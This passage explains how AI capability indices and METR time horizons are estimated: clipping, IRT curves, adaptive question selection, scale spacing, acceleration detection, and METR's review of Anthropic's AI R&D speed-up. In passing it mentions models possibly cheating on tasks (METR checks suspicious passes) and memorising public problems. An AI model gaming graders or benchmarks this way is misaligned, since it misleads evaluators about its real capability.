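A beta distribution can't produce exactly 0 or 1, so Epoch AI clips all scores to the range from 0.001 to 0.999 before fitting. A perfect score therefore counts as 99.9%. This value is a convention, and it is the same whether the model answered 45 questions correctly or 4,500.

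The limit at which Epoch AI clips perfect scores affects the estimated ability. With σ_b at 0.10, the ability that best fits a single perfect score on ARC-AGI is about 167. It would be about 163 if Epoch AI clipped at 0.99, and about 169 at 0.9999. In the full index, a model's other scores would reduce the effect, but Tim H (2026) found in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that it does not disappear.

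Epoch AI limits the effect of clipping by including a model in its index only if at least four of the model's scores, after adjustment for the floor and ceiling, fall between 0.1 and 0.9. Every model in the index therefore has some scores from the informative part of the curve. The rule does not eliminate clipping, because models that qualify keep all their other scores, including perfect ones. It also makes the index dependent on a supply of hard benchmarks. A new model that scored above 90% on all but three of its tests would be excluded until someone tested it on a harder benchmark.

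The priors matter most for benchmarks with few informative scores. The priors for ability and difficulty are wide and flat, so they do little to constrain extreme estimates. For slopes and noise levels, the fit uses all the benchmarks together to estimate which values are typical. A new benchmark on which every model scores 2% or 3% then gets a slope in the usual range unless its scores are clear evidence for a different one. This should prevent some of the large swings in the example with 3% and 4%, provided that the new benchmark resembles the others.

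The zero and unit are again conventions. Epoch AI rescales the fitted scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. Those two models have no error bars, and every other model's interval is relative to them. On the 2025 scale, the two models were 0.84 units apart, so 0.55 units a year corresponds to about 13 index points a year. Epoch AI says that a single index value means nothing by itself, but that in theory a gain of 10 points should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

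### The index in late 2026

Epoch AI's latest trend uses the index as of 1 September 2026. Epoch fitted one straight line to 13 models that were each the best reasoning model at release, and another to 10 earlier models without reasoning. The first line rises 14 points a year and the second rises 6. The latest model in the data to set a record is Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June, which scored 162.5 with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8.

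The trend line for reasoning models reaches 170 when extended to 1 January 2027. The 90% prediction interval for a record-setting model on that date is 166 to 176. This interval accounts for errors in the index and for the scatter of models around the line, but not for a change in the trend. Epoch AI estimated the errors in the index by refitting it to 500 resampled versions of the data.

GPT-6 Astra is an early test of the trend line, which gives 166 for late September, with an interval from 163 to 172. Lee estimated the model at 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and Mantell and Stewart later estimated it at 169. Both estimates are inside the interval, but the 3-point difference between them is more than two months of progress on the trend. Epoch AI fits all models and benchmarks together, so adding scores or changing the method can change the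 estimate for an old model too. A trend line should therefore use values from a single version of the index, not values recorded as each model came out.

By November, newer models had taken the lead. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that those two models rank highest in the index.

### Fitting single questions instead of whole benchmarks

Standard IRT works with individual questions. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses whole-benchmark scores to cover as wide a range of tasks and difficulties as possible, since many benchmarks publish nothing else. As a result, splitting one benchmark arbitrarily into two would roughly double its weight in the fit, even though the questions and answers would be the same. Using whole-benchmark scores also discards the information about which questions a model got right.

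In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) used the answers of 102 language models to six public benchmarks to estimate a difficulty and a slope for every question. They fitted each benchmark separately, after a single ability scale for all six gave worse results. To measure a new model, they hold these values fixed and estimate only the model's ability.

Their method, Fluid Benchmarking, also chooses the questions. After each answer it updates the estimate of the model's ability, then picks the question with the highest Fisher information, a measure of how much an answer would narrow the estimate:

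information = α² × P × (1 − P)

P is the model's chance of answering correctly. As with whole-benchmark scores, the information is greatest when P is 50%, but here a steeper slope also increases it. Weak models therefore get easy questions and strong models get hard ones, and questions with low slopes are rarely chosen.

Hofmann and colleagues tested this on six models, each at 61 to 94 points in its training. Since a model normally improves during training, a good measure should keep rising. They checked this with the rank correlation between training progress and measured performance, which is 1 for a measure that never falls. By the last 30% of OLMo2-7B's training, its accuracy on 500 random questions from HellaSwag, a test of common sense, had nearly stopped rising, but its ability as estimated from 500 chosen questions was still rising. Over the whole run, the correlation was 0.91 for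 accuracy and 0.99 for estimated ability.

Across all the models and benchmarks, with 500 questions each, the average correlation was 0.79 for accuracy on random questions. Estimating ability from random questions raised it to 0.85, and also choosing the questions raised it to 0.88, so most of the improvement came from using the questions' difficulties and slopes. With 100 questions, the figures were 0.64, 0.71 and 0.85, and most of the improvement came from choosing the questions.

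Question-level data can also reduce the problem of wrong answer keys. If the key is wrong, strong models tend to fail the question as often as weak ones do, or more often, so the question's estimated slope is low and Fluid Benchmarking rarely chooses it. On MMLU, random sets of 100 questions contained 0.75 mislabelled questions on average, compared with 0.01 in the sets that Fluid Benchmarking chose. A fit to whole-benchmark scores can't filter out these questions, because a wrong key shows up only as a lower overall score.

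These tests used fairly small models during training, so they are only indirect evidence about the frontier. Hofmann and colleagues point out a limit of the method there. All the questions that none of the 102 calibration models solved get the same top difficulty. A new model that is better than all of them will soon be given only those questions, and the method can't tell which are slightly too hard for the old models and which are far beyond them. The ceiling now depends on the strongest model in the calibration data instead of being fixed at 100% of the benchmark. Evaluators can raise it by adding newer models, until some model solves nearly every question.

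### Writing harder questions for stronger models

Once a model can solve nearly all the existing questions, evaluators need new ones. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) proposes Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, which generates harder questions and places them on the existing scale. The method uses the Rasch model, which has no slope parameters, because its specific objectivity should keep difficulties comparable when the set of evaluated models changes.

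One of Wang and colleagues' four test categories is following instructions under constraints. Each item combines a basic writing request with up to three constraints, such as a required length. Nine reference models, with abilities ranging from −1.25 to +0.96 logits, attempted each item 40 times. The researchers kept an item if at least one model passed it between 20% and 80% of the time, which left 183 items.

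A new model first takes items from this bank, whose difficulties stay fixed. If its estimated ability falls outside the reference models' range, a search program tries other combinations of requests and constraints. The program looks for items that the model passes about half the time, using more constraints when it passes too often and fewer when it fails too often. The nine reference models then attempt the new items, and their pass rates determine the items' difficulties on the old scale.

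When Wang and colleagues ran the search on the reference models, the stronger ones generally received harder items, with a rank correlation of 0.97 in this category. They then tried the full procedure on models from outside the reference group. Falcon-H1R-7B scored +1.38 on the original bank, above the top of the range. With 49 new items added, its estimate rose to +1.76, with a standard error of 0.03. The shift of 0.38 logits is far larger than that error, but the error understates the true uncertainty because it treats the items' difficulties as exactly known and leaves out the possibility that the new items measure something slightly different from the old ones.

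The reference models also limit how far up the scale item difficulty can be estimated reliably. Falcon was only 0.4 logits above the best reference model, so the reference model should still pass about 40% of the items at Falcon's level. If a new model were three logits ahead, the best reference model would pass only about 5% of the items at the new model's level, or two in 40 attempts, and the difficulty estimates would depend heavily on those two passes. The same lack of overlap makes it hard to link a benchmark to a much harder successor. Adding each new generation of models to the reference group would keep the gaps small, but it would require running more models on every new item.

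Items are also easier to generate in some fields than in others. A program can add another constraint to a writing request and check whether the answer satisfies it. But people or other AI systems have to write harder research mathematics problems or longer software projects and establish the correct answers.

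## Checking whether a common scale can carry a trend line

A straight trend line on a common scale assumes that every unit represents the same amount of progress. Benchmark scores support this assumption less than the tidy charts suggest.

### Where the spacing comes from

In the Rasch model, the chance that a model of ability θ solves an item of difficulty D is σ(θ − D). If we write A for exp(θ) and B for exp(D), the formula becomes:

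P(correct) = A / (A + B)

This is the same equation with new labels, so both versions predict every answer equally well and we couldn't use any data to choose between them. But if θ rises by one unit a year, A grows 2.7-fold a year, so the same frontier is a straight line on a chart of θ and an exponential curve on a chart of A.

The table follows an invented frontier on one benchmark, with a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

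| Year | Best score | Gain in points | θ | Gain in θ | exp(θ) | Gain in exp(θ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | | 0.00 | | 1.0 | |
| 1 | 70% | 20 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 85% | 15 | 1.73 | 0.89 | 5.7 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 94% | 9 | 2.75 | 1.02 | 15.7 | 10.0 |

Progress slows in score points, speeds up slightly in θ and speeds up sharply in exp(θ). The choice of scale therefore affects any forecast made by extending a straight line. For example, the best model now scores 44% on a second benchmark that is three units harder. Repeating last year's gain in θ gives a forecast of 68% for next year, while repeating last year's gain in exp(θ) gives 56%.

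The ability estimates C in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* match METR's time horizons fairly well through the formula exp(3.69C − 4.58), with an R² of 0.85. The frontier's steady gain of 0.55 units a year therefore corresponds to a 7.6-fold increase in time horizon each year. Someone who sees only the chart of C will get a very different impression of the pace from someone who sees only the chart of time horizons.

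Epoch AI's index gives each benchmark its own slope, so a gain of 10 index points multiplies the odds of success by about 8 on ARC-AGI and by about 2 on WeirdML. One argument for θ, that its unit has a fixed meaning because one more unit multiplies the odds by 2.7 on every item, therefore doesn't apply to this index.

The link curve, which converts the gap between ability and difficulty into a score, is also an assumption. The Rosetta Stone paper uses a sigmoid but also tries a clipped straight line, on which a 10-point gain means the same increase in ability at any score between 0% and 100%. The straight line had an R² of 0.868, and the sigmoid had 0.864. The sigmoid's AIC was better by 18 points, which would be strong evidence for it if the errors in the 1,324 scores were independent. They probably aren't, because a model that is unusually good at coding will beat its predicted scores on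 several benchmarks at once.

When many benchmarks overlap, the choice between these two curves matters less than it appears to from the table. A logistic curve is nearly straight between 20% and 80%, so the two curves give similar distances between models that have enough scores in that range. But the newest models often have nearly all their scores outside that range.

Training compute could provide an outside check on the scale's spacing. In three families of Meta's Llama models, each family trained with a single recipe, ability rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. Forecasters could calibrate the scale against compute if ten times the compute always added the same number of units, but it added about 0.46 units in the Llama 2 family and only 0.28 in the Llama 3.1 family. Extra compute may have helped the newer models less, or each unit may represent more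 progress at their level. Four models per family are too few to tell, and all of them are far below today's frontier.

### What re-spacing leaves unchanged

Stretching or squeezing the scale can't change the order of the models, the date when a model first passed 50% on a given benchmark, or the time between two developers reaching the same level. OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, has an estimated ability of 2.28, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, has 2.26. Apart from errors in the two estimates, Anthropic was about five months behind OpenAI at that level, however the scale is stretched or squeezed.

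Forecasts in these terms are safer but narrower. A forecaster can predict that models will pass two benchmarks in order of difficulty, or that one developer will stay about five months behind another. To predict when models will pass the harder benchmark, the forecaster also needs its distance from today's best model, which depends on the scale's spacing. Such a forecast is worth making with both the sigmoid and the clipped line. If the two dates are close, the choice of link curve has little effect on the result.

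### Above the best model

A forecast above today's frontier uses the part of the scale with the least data. The Rosetta Stone paper suggests that the difficulties of the newest benchmarks may be overestimated. If so, extending the ability trend to one of these benchmarks will give too late a date for when a model will solve half of it.

Wrong answer keys push the estimates in the same direction. The 2025 fit assumed that a perfect model would score 100% on every benchmark, so FrontierMath's faulty problems would have counted as very hard ones.

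An overestimated difficulty can also make a new model look too strong. Suppose a new benchmark's true difficulty is 3.4, but a small error in one early score has raised the forecaster's estimate to 4.2. A new model that scores 50% then appears to have an ability of 4.2 instead of 3.4, which overstates progress by about 17 months. Refitting the whole scale with the new score will correct part of the error, but if the model's other scores are nearly perfect, they provide little evidence against the higher figure.

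*Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of how Anthropic used the index for its Claude Mythos Preview model, notes that most of the benchmarks were below the model's level, which made its index score less certain. Different reasonable selections of benchmarks could also raise or lower the score.

Long forecasts depend even more on this part of the scale. The Rosetta Stone paper extends its trend by three years, to an ability of 4.4 in October 2028. That is 1.75 units above GPT-5, which is 1.25 units above Claude 2. This forecast doesn't tell us much about what such a model could do, because almost no benchmark has a well-measured difficulty in that range. A forecaster should wait until several models score between about 20% and 80% on a hard benchmark before using its difficulty as a milestone.

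### One ability or several

Rating models with a single number assumes that a model better at one thing is better at everything. The fit's errors show where this assumption fails. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than its overall ability predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, in which models identify where a photograph was taken, several Claude models scored lower than predicted and Gemini models scored higher.

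Principal component analysis can identify such patterns directly. It finds the weighted combination of benchmarks that accounts for the most variation between models, then the one that accounts for the most of what remains. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* cites an analysis by Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, who used nearly the same data and found that two components explained most of the variation. The first is roughly what the index measures. He called the second "Claudiness", a profile common in Claude models that combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

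Krakauer examines whether the first component explains less of the variation among newer models. In five well-known benchmarks, it explained 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among those from the following six months. In a set of four benchmarks, the share fell to 64% after September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. He interprets this as specialisation, with laboratories no longer all relying on larger models and more data.

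The evidence for this is thin. The 92% and 77% figures come from seven models each, and the 64% from four. Krakauer's permutation test, which shuffles each benchmark's scores to see what chance would produce, confirms the first component but no second one. Four models are too few to apply the test to the last period. He also finds that the first component's weights rotated by 6.4 degrees when the model DeepSeek V3 joined the data, and takes this as a change in what general ability means. But weights 6.4 degrees apart have a cosine similarity of 0.99, so they are almost the same. Removing that model from the full data rotates them by 5.6 degrees.

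Krakauer also removes the first component and finds that the remaining scores are mostly negatively correlated, which he interprets as trade-offs between skills. Much of this follows from the arithmetic, because when five benchmarks have nearly equal weights, removing their common component leaves remainders that add up to roughly zero for each model. Their average correlation therefore has to be about −0.25, and he reports −0.24. The positive correlations that remain are more informative, at +0.59 between competition mathematics and graduate-level science and +0.53 between school arithmetic and programming.

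A single scale fails more clearly when it includes people as well as models. Most people score nearly 100% on the ARC-AGI puzzles and close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern, so no single ranking can reproduce both results. A four-skill extension of the index from August 2026 gives each model and each of nine groups of people separate abilities in abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks and older question-answering tests. The best models are above all nine groups in scientific knowledge but below the human experts on puzzles, so the date when AI passes human experts depends on the skill.

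Estimating four numbers requires far more data than estimating one, and only 6% of the possible scores exist. Without extra assumptions, repeated runs of the fit produced different sets of skills. The researchers had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists at every skill, and that newer models in a family tend to be better, especially when releases are further apart. Even with these assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. The second assumption is awkward for forecasting because it builds some upward trend into the ability estimates. The original index avoids this by leaving out release dates.

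The single number for overall ability still predicts most scores well. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the average R² between predicted and actual scores was 0.81. The number also matched METR's time horizons better than a typical single benchmark did, with an R² of 0.85 against a median of 0.62. It is therefore a reasonable summary for comparing models that are years apart. It is less reliable for comparing two leading models from different developers, because their specialities can matter as much as the difference in their overall ability.

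A change in the mix of benchmarks is the greater danger for a trend line. Suppose models gain 20 points a year in coding and 10 in everything else. An index that gives coding a quarter of the weight will rise by 12.5 points a year, and one that gives it three-quarters will rise by 17.5. If coding tests gradually replaced other tests until coding's weight had grown from a quarter to three-quarters, the trend would steepen by 40% even though models were improving no faster in coding or anything else.

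Developers might also train their models for particular benchmarks. The Rosetta Stone paper checked for this by comparing benchmarks that leading laboratories had publicly reported with benchmarks that none had. Estimated abilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, equivalent to two or three months of progress. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps of that size, so the test found no clear sign of such training. However, it used only 19 benchmarks.

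### Detecting an acceleration

Detecting a change of pace requires a more reliable scale than forecasting from a steady trend, because it compares distances low on the scale with distances higher up. The Rosetta Stone researchers tested their method on simulated data in which the growth rate of ability suddenly doubled. They fitted two joined straight lines to the frontier, let the fit choose the date of the join, and flagged an acceleration if the second line was steep enough compared with the first. With moderate noise, they detected the doubling within two to three months. Noise affected detection time much more than the size of the acceleration did. Raising the noise from half to four times the baseline level made detection take about four times as long.

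In simulations with no acceleration, the method also falsely detected acceleration 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the series. If there is a one in ten chance that a doubling has begun, and the method detects nine out of ten real doublings, only about one alarm in five will be correct. The researchers therefore recommend using the method to flag cases that deserve a closer look.

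Results would probably be worse on real data than in the simulations. Each simulated model had a single ability, and the researchers discarded scores below 5% or above 95%, which removed most floor and ceiling effects. The simulated benchmarks also got harder at a constant rate, whereas developers publish new ones in bursts.

On the real scores, the method placed a break in April 2024. The frontier rose by 0.352 units per year before the break and 0.689 after it, a ratio of 1.95, just below the threshold of 2. Adding the sparse data from before 2023 lowers the ratio to about 1.7. Epoch AI found a 90% acceleration in its live index at the same date and considers this consistent with a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons in October 2024.

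The ratio depends on the scale's spacing. If we compress the scale by a factor of 1.95 above the frontier of April 2024, the models stay in the same order and the break disappears. A benchmark that lies entirely above that level fits as well as before, because its slope becomes 1.95 times as steep. That isn't implausible, since ARC-AGI's slope is already 2.6 times WeirdML's. Only benchmarks with informative scores on both sides of the break would fit worse, because their curves would acquire a kink. The case for a break in ability therefore depends on those benchmarks and on the assumption that their true curves have no kink.

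The benchmarks also changed at about the same time. More than half of those in the 2025 fit first appeared in April 2024 or later, and many of these newer ones test coding, mathematics or long tasks, which reasoning models are especially good at. The break could partly reflect this change in benchmarks.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* checked several measures and prepared the data for each in four ways, for example by using only record-setting models or only the main numbered releases. Progress sped up in 2024 on both an index built only from mathematics benchmarks and METR's time horizons, but not on WeirdML, a single benchmark. The WeirdML result is what we would expect if a changing mix of benchmarks caused the break, but a single benchmark is also noisier than an index and could miss a real acceleration. The evidence favours some speed-up in 2024, but "almost twice as fast"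 describes growth in index points.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November 2026, an index of this kind became the main public evidence for a much larger claim, that AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining this claim for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power and staffing. Their main measurement used AECI, Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's index.

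According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Since 1.1 is well below the interval's lower end, the interval leaves out much of the uncertainty about method. METR concluded overall that the rate of progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, and that 1.3 or 3 times the old rate would not be surprising.

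The ratio fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Anthropic may also have sped up more than the others. The index can't distinguish these explanations. Claude models' uneven abilities add to the difficulty because they make the result depend on how many of the benchmarks test coding.

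All three of the scale's weaknesses affect this estimate. If a unit at the top of the scale represented about half as much progress as a unit lower down, the ratio of 1.9 would correspond to no acceleration. Ability estimates are also least certain for the newest models, and a few overestimated benchmarks would make the end of the line steeper. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview's jump on the index, adds that Anthropic may optimise more heavily for its internal benchmarks, which would raise its own scores relative to Epoch AI's independent tests.

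METR had other evidence, so its conclusion may depend less on the spacing than the published figures do. But Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to rely mainly on the index. No version of the index could show what caused the acceleration, since it contains only scores. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

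Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, but left out the unit of measurement. Anthropic's safety policy has a similar problem. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that one of the policy's thresholds requires progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. She concludes that Anthropic has already crossed it. If progress is measured on an index, whether a company has crossed such a threshold depends partly on the link curve and the choice of benchmarks, so the policy should fix both in advance.

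Errors in the ratio also grow in later calculations. Cotra estimates how much faster Anthropic's researchers must work for overall progress to double. Part of the progress comes from more computing power, so better methods have to supply the whole increase, and she thinks they must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. In her simple model, researchers' labour must then speed up by the square of that figure, or roughly six to nine times, which she widens to four to nine to allow for uncertainty. With METR's all-developer ratio of 1.4 instead of 2, the same steps give a labour speed-up of about three times.

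Dates would provide evidence that doesn't depend on the scale's spacing. If Anthropic has pulled ahead, other developers should take longer than before to match each of its models on the same benchmarks. However, a growing lead in months would not show that progress had doubled, and the comparison would not detect an acceleration that all developers shared.

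## Measuring capability by how long tasks take people

The points on a capability index have no meaning outside the index, so a forecaster can stretch the scale and still fit every score. METR tries to avoid this by measuring models in hours of skilled human work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced its measure, the 50% time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled person when a model completes tasks of that length with a 50% success rate. Hours are a familiar unit. Tasks also have no maximum length, so the horizon can keep doubling where a benchmark score would stop at 100%.

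The estimate still depends on a list of tasks, and every list has a longest task. It also depends on the time people take being a good guide to how difficult a task is for models.

### From human times to a horizon

METR first times people on the tasks. They are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the models, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if two people succeed in one hour and four hours, the length is two hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it mostly uses an expert's estimate. Such tasks make up 29% of the total, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026) in *On the estimation and validity of AI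 time horizons*.

The model then attempts every task, usually six to eight times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Staff check suspicious passes for cheating. Finally, METR fits a curve to the model's results:

p = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

In this equation, t is the task's length in human time and p is the model's chance of success. The equation is an IRT curve that uses the logarithm of human time instead of an estimated difficulty. Fitting it means finding the values of h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable, with less weight given to each task in a large family of similar ones. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so h is the time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer.

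The same curve gives the horizon for any other success rate. At 80% the odds of success are 4 to 1, so

ln 4 = β(ln h − ln t)

t = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

With h = 12 hours and β = 0.6, which are close to METR's fit for Claude Opus 4.6, the factor (1/4)^(1/0.6) is about 0.099, and the 80% horizon is 71 minutes. So a model with a 12-hour horizon still fails one in five tasks that take a person little more than an hour. The 99% horizon on this curve would be about 20 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate.

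A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people. The model's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% on each. METR reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always passed about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The two hours is the time needed by someone new to the project, such as a freelancer. Someone who already knew the code might need much less.

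### The longest task in the suite

METR released Time Horizon 1.1 in early 2026 with 228 tasks. It lists 31 of them as taking people eight hours or more, and had timed people on only 5 of those. None of the tasks is longer than 30 hours.

If a model passed all 228 tasks every time, raising h would always improve the fit, so there would be no best estimate. A perfect score on an ordinary benchmark has an infinite logit for the same reason. The estimate becomes unreliable well before a model passes every task. With a slope of 0.6, a model with a 100-hour horizon should pass 75% of 16-hour tasks, and a model with a 200-hour horizon should pass 82%. Even if all 31 long tasks took 16 hours, doubling the horizon from 100 to 200 hours would raise the expected number of passes by only about two.

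Running each task more times adds little precision, because a model tends to get the same result on each attempt. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated attempts were all passes or all failures. The type of curve METR uses would predict about 60% if attempts were independent. Precision therefore depends mainly on the number of different tasks.

METR estimates its confidence intervals by repeatedly drawing random samples of task families, tasks and attempts from its data and refitting the curve to each sample. A sample that leaves out most of a model's failures on long tasks will produce a very long horizon. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, a factor of about 12, or 3.6 doublings. At the pace METR had measured since 2023, 3.6 doublings would take nearly 16 months.

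On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. For forecasters, 16 hours had in effect become the suite's ceiling. A longer estimate was evidence that a model had passed the reliable range, but it didn't show by how much.

### Three changes that moved Claude Opus 4.6

In March 2026, METR published a study of how much its time-horizon estimates depended on choices in the analysis. The estimate for Opus 4.6 changed the most, because it was closest to the upper end of the suite's task lengths and the tasks constrained its fitted curve least.

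The study began with a mistake that METR had just corrected. METR's fitting procedure had included a regularization term, a penalty on β², which made every curve slightly too shallow. This made the estimated horizons of strong models too long. Most of the tasks are shorter than a strong model's horizon, so the curve has to be extended from those results down to 50%, and a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. For example, if a model passes 80% of 71-minute tasks, a slope of 0.6 puts its horizon at 12 hours, while a slope of 0.55 puts it at nearly 15. For weak models, most tasks are longer than the horizon, and the same penalty made the estimate too low.

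Removing the penalty cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The newsletter Natural 20 initially reported a horizon of 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6, with an upper bound of 98 hours. After the correction, the estimate was just under 12 hours.

METR's second test had a stranger result. METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, which is strictly better than what the model did, yet its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A curve's fit is scored by the probability it gives to the results, so confident mistakes carry a heavy penalty. Failing a task that the curve gives a 99.9% chance of passing lowers the log-likelihood by 6.9, ten times as much as failing one that it gives a 50% chance. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks, so the best fit was a shallow curve that made those failures less improbable. Once the failures were changed to passes, the curve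 could be steeper.

The 80% horizon rose to just over two hours in this test, which implies a slope of about 0.95. The two curves then predict the following success rates.

| Task length | Actual results (h = 12 hours, β = 0.6) | Perfect on short tasks (h = 9 hours, β ≈ 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | 99.7% |
| 15 minutes | 91% | 97% |
| 1 hour | 82% | 89% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 68% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 43% |
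| 30 hours | 37% | 24% |

The curves differ by two points at four hours and by 13 points at 30 hours, where there are hardly any tasks to show which curve is right. A few mistakes on tasks that take a person minutes can therefore change the estimate for tasks that take days.

METR tried other curves, including some that always leave a small chance of failure on easy tasks. For Opus 4.6, reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50% horizon and 2 in the 80% horizon. The method that best predicted results on task families left out of the fit used a single slope for all models. It gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of a little over eight hours, which has better statistical support than the published 12 hours.

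METR's third test dropped the tasks whose statements and solutions are public, about 15% of the suite. Most models' horizons changed by 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of that drop came from five AI research problems from the RE-Bench benchmark. The previous model, Opus 4.5, had failed one of these problems every time and passed three others between 25% and 50% of the time. Opus 4.6 passed three of those four every time and the fourth 86% of the time.

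METR concluded that the scores were probably genuine, even though such a jump on public tasks looks like a sign that the answers were in the training data. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and simple checks found no sign of memorisation. The problems involve improving a program against a numerical target, and Opus 4.6 is unusually good at that kind of work elsewhere too. METR also concluded that the test mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate. All of these alternative estimates are within the original interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, most of them in its lower part.

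### How a new task list changed the trend

A forecaster usually cares less about one model's horizon than about how fast horizons grow. The growth rate also depends on the tasks. To make Time Horizon 1.1, METR added 73 tasks to its original 170, removed 15 and revised 53. It then re-estimated the horizons of 14 models.

| Model | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | −35% |
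| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 min | 3.6 min | −57% |
| o3 | 94 min | 121 min | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 min | 214 min | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 320 min | +11% |

The revision lowered the estimated time horizons of the old models and raised those of the new ones. The gap between the second GPT-4 and GPT-5 grew from 4.0 doublings to 5.9, and the doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Over two years, the horizon would grow by a factor of 21 at the old rate and 48 at the new one. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which would change the trend even if the models were identical.

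Most of the change came from the tasks. METR had also moved to new testing software, and when it ran the same tasks with the old and new software, five models' horizons changed by 5% to 35%. But some rose and others fell, so the software doesn't explain the steeper trend.

METR notes that the new doubling time is within the old one's confidence interval of 129 to 211 days, but also points out that this is less reassuring than it seems. The interval describes how the estimate might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and the two suites share most of their tasks. Revising only part of the suite moved the estimate nearly to the edge of the interval.

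The doubling time also depends on the starting date. On the new suite, it was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. Since 2019, it was 196 days with either suite, though METR had to reuse its old estimates for the earliest models. A forecaster who quotes a doubling time should state both the suite and the first year.

The larger suite made individual estimates more precise. The upper bound for Opus 4.5 dropped from 4.4 times its estimate to 2.3 times. But this came from doubling the number of long tasks, while the number of those that people had completed under timed conditions fell from 6 to 5. The intervals don't include errors in the estimated task lengths.

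### The November 2026 update

Kinniment and colleagues released METR's next revision in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it added tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original suite, along with more open-ended ones. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on the new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Kinniment and colleagues estimated that horizons double about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase each year.

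Adding the 27 hours to the end of the old series would be a mistake. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February, nine months earlier, so joining the two figures would imply a doubling time of nearly eight months and suggest that progress had slowed to less than half the pace METR measured. More likely, the two suites give different horizons for the same model, as the first revision did for GPT-5. The old figure may also have been too high, for the reasons METR gave in March. Comparing the two periods requires a doubling time estimated from old and new models on the same tasks.

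Raising the ceiling therefore meant that METR, like anyone who introduces a harder benchmark, had to relate the new results to the old ones. METR has an advantage over most benchmark designers because both suites measure task length in hours, so the units already match. But an hour-long task in one suite can be harder for a model than an hour-long task in the other, so results from the two suites may still not be comparable.

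The same models did worse on the open-ended tasks. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its employees didn't consider any of the results useful. The models also graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Developers can use automatic feedback to train models on tasks that a program can mark, but much less easily on open-ended ones. The 3.6-month doubling time may therefore be a poor guide to progress in choosing a research direction or judging an unfinished argument, and no single time horizon would describe both open-ended work and work that a program can mark.

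### Longer is not always harder

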